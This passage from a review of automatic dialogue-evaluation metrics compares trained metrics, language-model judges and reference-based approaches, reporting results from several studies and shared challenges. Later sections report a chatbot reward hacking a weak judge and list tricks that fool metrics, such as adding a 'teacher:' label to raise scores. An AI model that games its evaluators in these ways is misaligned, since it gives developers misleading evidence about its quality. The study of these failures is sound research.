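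3. The teacher labels these replies, and the program discards every label in which the teacher has less than 70% confidence. About 2.6 million examples remain.
4. A "student" network trains on 600,000 of them. It also learns to guess hidden words and to give similar answers when a reply changes slightly. Its score for a reply is the probability that the reply is relevant.

Only one of the four collections involved human work, but the student learns from all four. The table gives Spearman correlations for the teacher, the student and DEB, the best of the earlier metrics in this test. The last two datasets are unlike anything in the student's dialogue training data.

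| Dataset | Teacher | Student | DEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.501 | 0.579 | 0.486 |
| PersonaChat | 0.528 | 0.621 | 0.579 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.218 | 0.520 | 0.116 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.345 | 0.374 | 0.395 |
| Film dialogue | 0.383 | 0.537 | 0.649 |
| Twitter | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Mean | 0.371 | 0.476 | 0.407 |

The largest gain was on Topical-Chat, which the student had seen in training but the teacher had not. On the two datasets that were new to both, the student did better than the teacher on films and slightly worse on Twitter. DEB, which was trained on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges, remained well ahead on films. Self-training worked mostly by exposing the student to more kinds of conversation, and it helped less with kinds the student still hadn't seen. Zhang and colleagues propose adding films and Twitter to the training data, but the same problem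 would then arise with the next new dataset.

The following year, the same group tried changing the network as well. The metric in Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), *PoE*, short for Panel of Experts, has one shared RoBERTa encoder and five small add-on modules called adapters, one for each of five collections. For a familiar kind of conversation, PoE uses the matching adapter. For an unfamiliar one, it scores the reply with all five and takes the average:

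score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

On five datasets from outside its training collections, PoE had an average Spearman correlation of 0.429. A single network with the same encoder and training data, but no adapters, reached 0.403, so the adapters added less than 0.03. Retraining the relevance part of USR on the new data produced a much larger gain, raising its average from 0.209 to 0.366.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that pooling didn't help USR, but the researchers had filtered the new examples. They used DEB to label them all and kept only those it labelled with at least 90% confidence. They also added Reddit conversations. Together, the results suggest that variety helps when the bad examples are filtered out, although the tests used different datasets and different parts of USR.

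One dataset of film dialogue, where the correlation was 0.67, also raises PoE's average a lot. The replies in that dataset are either real or random lines, so the task is close to the one PoE was trained on. On the four datasets with replies from chatbots, PoE's average correlation was 0.37.

Zhang and colleagues then adapted PoE to each dataset with a small number of its human ratings. Training on 5% of the rated replies (only about 50) and using another 5% to choose when to stop raised its correlation on ConTurE, a set of replies from recent chatbots, by more than 0.11. With 20% for each purpose, the average correlation over all 16 datasets rose from 0.48 to 0.60. These gains are too large, though it is hard to guess by how much, because the researchers tested PoE on the full datasets, including the replies they had used for training.

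### Shared tests on new chatbots

The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of public competitions, has tested metrics on new data several times. Teams develop metrics on one set of rated conversations, and the organisers test them on another. This makes it harder to tune a metric to the test data.

The winner of the tenth challenge combined five metrics, weighting each by how well it agreed with human ratings on part of the dataset being scored. PoE used no ratings from the datasets it scored, yet it averaged 0.45 on the four out-of-domain datasets for which both have results, compared with 0.41 for the winner.

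For the eleventh challenge, the organisers collected new conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and BlenderBot 3. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in English, Chinese and Spanish. The best team averaged a Spearman correlation of 0.488 for single replies, compared with 0.184 for the organisers' baseline. The team combined trained networks with ratings from ChatGPT. Some of the replies also came from ChatGPT, which may have raised or lowered the team's result.

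Wang and colleagues came second with 0.366, using a trained network without a language-model judge. Their results for each language show what happened on new data:

| Language | Development data | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.423 | 0.221 |
| Chinese | 0.405 | 0.311 |
| Spanish | 0.398 | 0.564 |

The network's correlation fell by almost half on the English test, to below the baseline's 0.294, but rose on the Spanish test. Most of the English replies came from conversations with the new chatbots, while most of the Spanish ones came from the previous challenge, which had also supplied some of the development data. The new chatbots may not be the only reason for the fall, because the English test also covered qualities the network was bad at scoring. Its correlation was 0.57 for how much content a reply had and 0.03 for grammar.

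A second test used English conversations that a program had paraphrased. No team beat the baseline at rating whole conversations. The baseline scored 0.480, and the team that had won with ChatGPT's help scored 0.303. The test included only 59 conversations, so this difference could be due to chance.

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelfth challenge, held in 2025, which asked teams to rate whole conversations on ten qualities, such as empathy and curiosity. The organisers limited teams to open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The development data had 185 conversations from 2023 and early 2024. The test data had 120 from late 2024, and some of the chatbots were different. The baseline, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a simple prompt, beat both teams with an average correlation of 0.168.

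Even that figure overstates the baseline's performance, because the organisers ignored minus signs when they averaged. With the signs included, the baseline's average is 0.12. A metric that gave random scores to 120 conversations would get about 0.07 by the official method. The larger judges in MEDAL did much better on overall quality, so the size limit may partly explain the baseline's low score.

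*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's entries. The team trained some networks on human ratings and prompted other models without training them. These are the average correlations, again without signs.

| Method | Development data | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicting a number | 0.42 | 0.15 |
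| Network choosing a category | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Prompted language models | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The trained networks seem to have failed as ADEM did, though they use no reference. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect the networks overfitted, meaning they learned quirks of the training data. They also point to the small dataset, the single rater per conversation and a change in the rating scales.

Differences in rating scales may explain more of the first network's fall from 0.42 to 0.15 than the paper suggests. The network's best development results, between 0.68 and 0.79, were for relevance, avoiding repetition, proactivity and curiosity. Ratings of these four qualities ran from 0 to 100, but most were between 6 and 10, probably because some raters used a scale up to 10 and others a scale up to 100. A network could then get a high correlation just by recognising which batch a conversation came from.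 That would not work on the test data, where everyone used the same scale. On the other six qualities, the network's average correlation, counting negative correlations as negative, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The overall fall is therefore weak evidence that the network did worse on new conversations, since it may never have been good at judging the first four qualities.

Mendonça and colleagues explain the low test results differently: all the automatic metrics gave the chatbot Mistral relatively high scores, while people ranked it much lower. The baseline, which used no reference reply and was not trained on the challenge's ratings, also overrated Mistral.

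## What is lost when the reference is dropped

It isn't clear why all the automatic metrics in the twelfth challenge overrated Mistral. One possibility is that language models give high scores to text that resembles their own. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that every reference-free metric has this kind of bias. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use such metrics to measure progress, even on tasks that have no references.

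### A metric as a text generator

A program that writes text needs a function to score possible outputs and a way to search for the one with the highest score:

best output = arg max score(x, y) over all outputs y

An unreferenced metric scores an output, such as a reply, using only that output and the input, such as a conversation. A developer can therefore turn the metric into a text generator by searching for the output with the highest score, and no other generator can score higher on that metric. A referenced metric also depends on a human text that the generator doesn't have, so a developer can't search directly for the highest score.

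Deutsch and colleagues ran such searches for two translation metrics and one summarisation metric. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a "Kater", which can mean a hangover or a tomcat. The human translation scored −1.6. The best-scoring translation the search could find said he had "one powerful cat" and scored −0.4.

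The searches found texts that scored higher than every existing system on all three metrics. On COMET-QE, a version of COMET that doesn't use a reference, the best German-to-English score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But metrics that use references rated these texts average or worse. Human translations also did badly on Prism-src, where only one German-to-English system scored lower. COMET-QE was less biased against human text, probably because it was trained on human ratings.

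Deutsch and colleagues then used the texts from their searches as references. Comparing each system's output with these texts gave almost the same results as the unreferenced metrics, with average system-level correlations between 0.88 and 0.95. They infer that an unreferenced metric roughly measures similarity to the output it would score highest.

This inference is weaker than the correlations make it seem. Because the systems differed in quality, any two metrics that track quality would correlate strongly, even if neither is biased. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that in 2021 Agrawal, Foster and colleagues found no evidence that such a bias made Prism-src rank systems wrongly. No people rated the optimised texts, so the evidence that they were poor comes from reference-based metrics.

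The formal argument also proves less than it seems to. A person who rates a reply from the conversation alone also uses only x and y, and nobody thinks that makes human ratings worthless. The quality of the output that the metric scores highest is what matters, and the cat translation shows that this output can be bad.

### From translation to dialogue

The experiments covered one translation dataset and two summarisation datasets. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that other tasks have the same problem but didn't test any.

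The part about optimisation should also apply to dialogue, where Mehri and Eskenazi had the same worry about chatbots that choose their replies with a network like USR's. The advice to collect references instead applies less well, because good replies vary more than good translations do. Deutsch and colleagues do approve of using unreferenced metrics for diagnosis, such as flagging translations that need correcting. Looking for bad replies in live conversations is a similar use.

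A judge much stronger than the chatbots it scores is also less of a worry. If the reply it prefers is better than anything they produce, similarity to that reply is a reasonable guide to quality. The newest chatbots are harder to score this way because they may be as good as any available judge. Language-model judges also tend to prefer their own output, according to research reviewed in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*.

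Developers can correct some of this bias with human ratings. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 replies. People also check 200 of those replies and approve 70%, while the judge approves 80% of the same 200. Subtracting this 10-point difference from the judge's overall approval rate gives an estimate of 70% for all 10,000. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any correction method still needs at least half as many human labels as evaluation without a judge.

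### Facts the judge doesn't know

A reference can supply a fact the judge lacks, such as the time of the last train, so its benefit should depend on the judge's existing knowledge. The results in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* support this. The table gives the average accuracy of the paper's 11 judges at picking the answer people preferred, first on MT-bench conversations and then across all five datasets.

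| Prompt | Reference answer | MT-bench | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | None | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| HREF-Base | None | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Ref-Free | None | 70.9% | 73.7% |
| Self-Ref | The judge's own | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| LLMBar-Ref | GPT-4o's | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's | 76.7% | 79.1% |

Over all five datasets, RefEval beats every prompt without a reference by at least five percentage points. On conversations, it leads HREF-Base by only 0.2 points, but it leads Ref-Free, which the same researchers wrote, by 5.8 points. The apparent value of a reference in conversation therefore depends heavily on the prompt used for comparison.

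A small Mistral model's average accuracy as a judge rose from 61.2% without a reference (Ref-Free) to 69.6% with one (RefEval), while the largest Llama model's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. These judges are now old, and stronger ones may gain even less from a reference written by GPT-4o. But with human-edited references, even the strongest judges in the study improved on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

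*From Text to Voice* (2026) compares judging with and without the correct tool call on voice assistants that operate software tools. The judges ranked three assistants in broadly the same order in both settings, but gave all three higher scores when they didn't see the correct call. The paper suggests that judges who see the correct call penalise harmless differences from it. Judges who don't see it may also overlook real mistakes. Either way, scores from the two settings aren't comparable.

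### Judges that answer first

A judge can also write its own answer before marking someone else's. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judges, mostly on exam questions and mathematics. They first had the judges mark answers without a reference. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the share of answers each judge marked as correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share.

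The judges had much higher F1 scores on questions they could answer themselves, but much of this gap would appear even if their knowledge made no difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.91 on the questions it answered correctly and 0.35 on those it got wrong. F1 depends on how many of the answers being judged are correct. A judge that accepts everything scores 0.89 when 80% are correct and 0.33 when 20% are. Other models usually get the same questions wrong as the judge, so fewer of the answers to those questions are correct. Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating correct answers from incorrect ones. After this adjustment, the link between answering a question and judging it was weak in 25 of 33 cases.

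Using the judge's own answer as a reference strengthened the link, raising the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, however, it helped only judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a right one for disagreeing with it. Answering first makes a judge use what it knows more consistently, but it adds no outside information. Lin and colleagues tested only single questions, not conversations with several turns.

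### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge given a reference may not use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. The judges were supposed to follow the reference they were given, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have counted as correct.

On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether answers agreed with the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance, when the original references were replaced with random answers of the same type. Most of the judges' mistakes were rejections of answers that agreed with the new reference. These mistakes almost disappeared when the new reference matched something a judge wrongly believed, so the judges had understood the task. Asking them to reason first or giving them more detailed instructions didn't solve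 the problem.

This matters when a fact has changed since the judge's training. If a train company has moved its last train from 11.40 to 11.10, a judge trained on the old timetable may reject the right answer even when given the new one. Newer judges seem much less prone to this. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every dataset. On the science questions, the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering fell from 99% to 85%, while the non-reasoning version fell from 99% to 49%.

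### Replies that fool a metric

A metric can agree well with people on ordinary replies and still give a high score to nonsense. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, tested this on 100 contexts from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat. For each context, a program produced about 20 bad replies of four kinds:

- the human reply with a label such as "user:" in front of it
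- a stock phrase such as "I don't know"
- the human reply with its words shuffled, repeated or removed
- a copy of the previous turn, alone or followed by the human reply

The table gives each metric's Kendall correlation with human ratings of ordinary replies, followed by how often the metric failed to score the human reply above a bad one. UniEval is a network trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a reply. The others are prompted language models.

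| Metric | Correlation, DailyDialog | Correlation, Topical-Chat | Fooled, DailyDialog | Fooled, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.349 | 0.487 | 23% | 1% |
| Mixtral | 0.514 | 0.440 | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.508 | 0.473 | 17% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.616 | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 0.590 | 3% | 1% |

On DailyDialog, Mixtral's scores agreed with human ratings much better than UniEval's did, but the two misjudged bad replies equally often. UniEval's main weakness was repetition. It failed on 76% of the replies that copied from the context in DailyDialog, compared with 4% in Topical-Chat. This may be partly because UniEval was trained on examples based on Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that Topical-Chat's longer replies also make copying easier to detect, which would help explain why the other metrics did better there too.

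The two versions of GPT-4o differ only in how they produce a score. The ordinary version gives a whole number. The weighted version uses the probability P(v) that the model assigns to each possible score v:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Suppose the model gives one reply a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5. The ordinary version gives both a 4, but the weighted version gives them 4.4 and 4.3. With a label in front of the reply, the ordinary version failed 27% of the time on DailyDialog and the weighted version 3%. Much of this difference arises because the test counts ties as failures. A tie between a good reply and the same reply with "user:" in front of it isn't a serious mistake unless developers can raise their scores by adding such labels, as happened in a 2023 competition where adding "teacher:"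 to replies improved their scores on DialogRPT.

Vasselli and colleagues tested only unreferenced metrics, so their results don't show how much a reference would help. BLEU would pass their test almost automatically, because the human reply is the reference and so gets the top score. But a reference isn't enough by itself, since ADEM had one and still scored scrambled replies as highly as intact ones.

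### Scores as training rewards

A chatbot trained to get high scores from a metric will learn to give replies that the metric overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, this happened even with a human reference.

Researchers trained a small Qwen model to predict the next turn in DailyDialog conversations. It wrote 16 replies to each context, and a second copy of Qwen compared each one with the real human reply. This judge awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the human reply. During training, the average reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the model could reason before replying.

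After training, the replies became long and overly polite, repeated earlier turns, or offered several possible replies in brackets. When two people compared 100 of them with the real replies, the trained models never won, whereas the original model had won 36.5% of the time. A reward for completeness encourages long replies, because adding text can only help a reply include what the reference contains. Penalizing length led the models to exploit the reward in other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool but too expensive to use in training.

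Training worked when the researchers dropped the judge and kept the human replies, teaching the model to assign a higher probability to what the person had really said. The average log-probability of the real replies rose from −3.56 to −1.72 with ordinary training, and to −1.24 when the model learned to reason first. With the judge's rewards, it had fallen to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. The version that learned to reason won 49.75% of comparisons with real human replies, so it was about as good as a person by this test. The human replies were valuable as training data, but using a weak judge to compare the model's replies with them was not safe.

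A judge with references can still give better rewards than the same judge without them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* had two small models each write five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, then trained them to prefer the best answer to the worst. The table shows the models' scores on AlpacaEval for each method of picking the best and worst answers. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's.

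| Source of the reward | Reference | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Yes | 56.4 | 50.9 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 58.8 | 55.3 |
| The model itself | No | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| The model itself | Yes | 73.1 | 70.0 |
| ArmoRM, trained on human preferences | No | 73.9 | 66.8 |

References improved the models' judgments of their own answers by about five points. But ArmoRM did about as well for Llama without references, so training on human preferences can make up for a missing reference. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming and much smaller for Qwen on creative tasks, which are closer to small talk. All the final scores came from language-model judges, so they may partly reflect reward hacking.

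### When the reference is the problem

References also cause errors, because a judge that follows its reference closely will repeat every mistake in it. GPT-5 did well in the test by Lee and colleagues because it followed a false reference more than 95% of the time when marking answers. If someone writes the wrong departure time in the reference, such a judge will mark the correct time as wrong.

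A reference can also make a judge too strict. With one of the prompts in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), the judge checks whether a reply contains the same information as the reference. "Nah, let's do something active" would fail this check, as it did with BLEU, because the reference accepts the movie. RefEval's prompt includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which makes sense for a factual question but not for a chat between friends.

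Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) survey many kinds of text in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* and single out dialogue as a task for which references are hard to create. Metrics that need references can't run on live conversations, so a reference-free metric is more useful there, even if it has known faults.

### Using the reference as a yardstick

A metric can also use a reference without requiring replies to resemble it. In *RADE*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed annotators a conversation, a human reply with a score, and a chatbot's reply to rate. If the human reply had a score of 3 and an annotator thought the chatbot's reply was better, the annotator would give it more than 3, however different the two replies were. Forty annotators rated replies this way in about 10,000 conversations.

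The metric, also called RADE, is a network that reads the context, the reference and the chatbot's reply, and predicts a score for both replies. It doesn't see the reference's human score, which it uses only in training. One part of its training loss applies when people preferred the chatbot's reply:

L = −log( e^a / (e^h + e^a) )

Here a is the predicted score of the chatbot's reply and h is the predicted score of the human reference. If a and h are both 3, the loss is 0.69. If a is 4 and h is 3, the loss falls to 0.31. RADE can therefore learn to score a reply above the reference, which BLEU can't do.

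Shi and colleagues first trained RADE on about 54,000 rated examples from other datasets, then on their own ratings. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings on their three test sets. QuantiDCE is an unreferenced metric that they retrained on the same ratings.

| Metric | Twitter | EmpatheticDialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.296 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| QuantiDCE, retrained | 0.458 | 0.589 | 0.278 |
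| RADE, first stage only | 0.472 | 0.650 | 0.386 |
| RADE, both stages | 0.601 | 0.863 | 0.470 |

RADE did best on all three, but this doesn't show how much the reference contributed, because the two networks differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues tested two versions of RADE without parts of its loss, and both did worse. They don't report a version without the reference.

RADE was also tested on Mehri and Eskenazi's conversations with chatbots, which have no references. Its correlation was 0.381 with a substitute reply retrieved from other conversations and 0.343 with one GPT-3 wrote for the actual context. The best unreferenced metric reached 0.319. Oddly, the retrieved reply worked at least as well as the one written for the conversation. RADE may rely mostly on the context and on what it learned from ratings, so the exact reference matters little.

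### References and rubrics written by models

Language models write references cheaply. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the 60,000 for the training experiment for about $40.

The argument by Deutsch and colleagues still applies when a model writes the reference. If the model writes it from the conversation alone, the final score still depends only on the conversation and the reply, and the metric is biased towards the kind of answer that model would write. A model-written reference can still improve the metric when the writing model has more knowledge than the judge, as GPT-4o did in the tests of RefEval, or when it can look up facts that the judge can't.

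A rubric written for the conversation is less restrictive than a reference. For the movie suggestion, it might require a reply to accept or decline and, if it declines, to propose something else. Both the reply about the Turing film and the one suggesting something active would pass. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, judges that wrote their own reference averaged 73.3% accuracy, and those that also wrote a list of criteria averaged 74.6%. On MT-bench, adding the criteria raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.0%, slightly above the 74.6% for the basic prompt, which used neither. That is a small gain for two extra steps, though a rubric written by a stronger model or a person might add more.

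### What each kind of metric needs

The table compares the main kinds of metric. All of them also need some human ratings so that developers can check them.

| Kind of metric | Needed for each reply, besides the reply itself | Needed beforehand | Live conversations | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU, METEOR) | Reference | Nothing | No | Low scores for good replies that differ from the reference |
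| Trained on ratings, with a reference (ADEM) | Context and reference | Thousands of ratings | No | Little agreement with people on new data |
| Reference as a yardstick (RADE) | Context and reference | Thousands of ratings | Only with a substitute reference | Lower accuracy without ratings of similar conversations |
| Trained on ratings, without a reference (Zhao and colleagues' RoBERTa metric) | Context | Hundreds of ratings | Yes | Lower accuracy on other kinds of conversation |
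| Trained on real and false replies (MAUDE) | Context | Recorded conversations | Yes | Misses mistakes unlike its negative samples |
| Language-model judge | Context and rubric | Nothing | Yes | Accepts plausible errors and may prefer text like its own |
| Language-model judge with a reference | Context, rubric and reference | Nothing | Only with a model-written reference | Repeats the reference's errors or overrules it |
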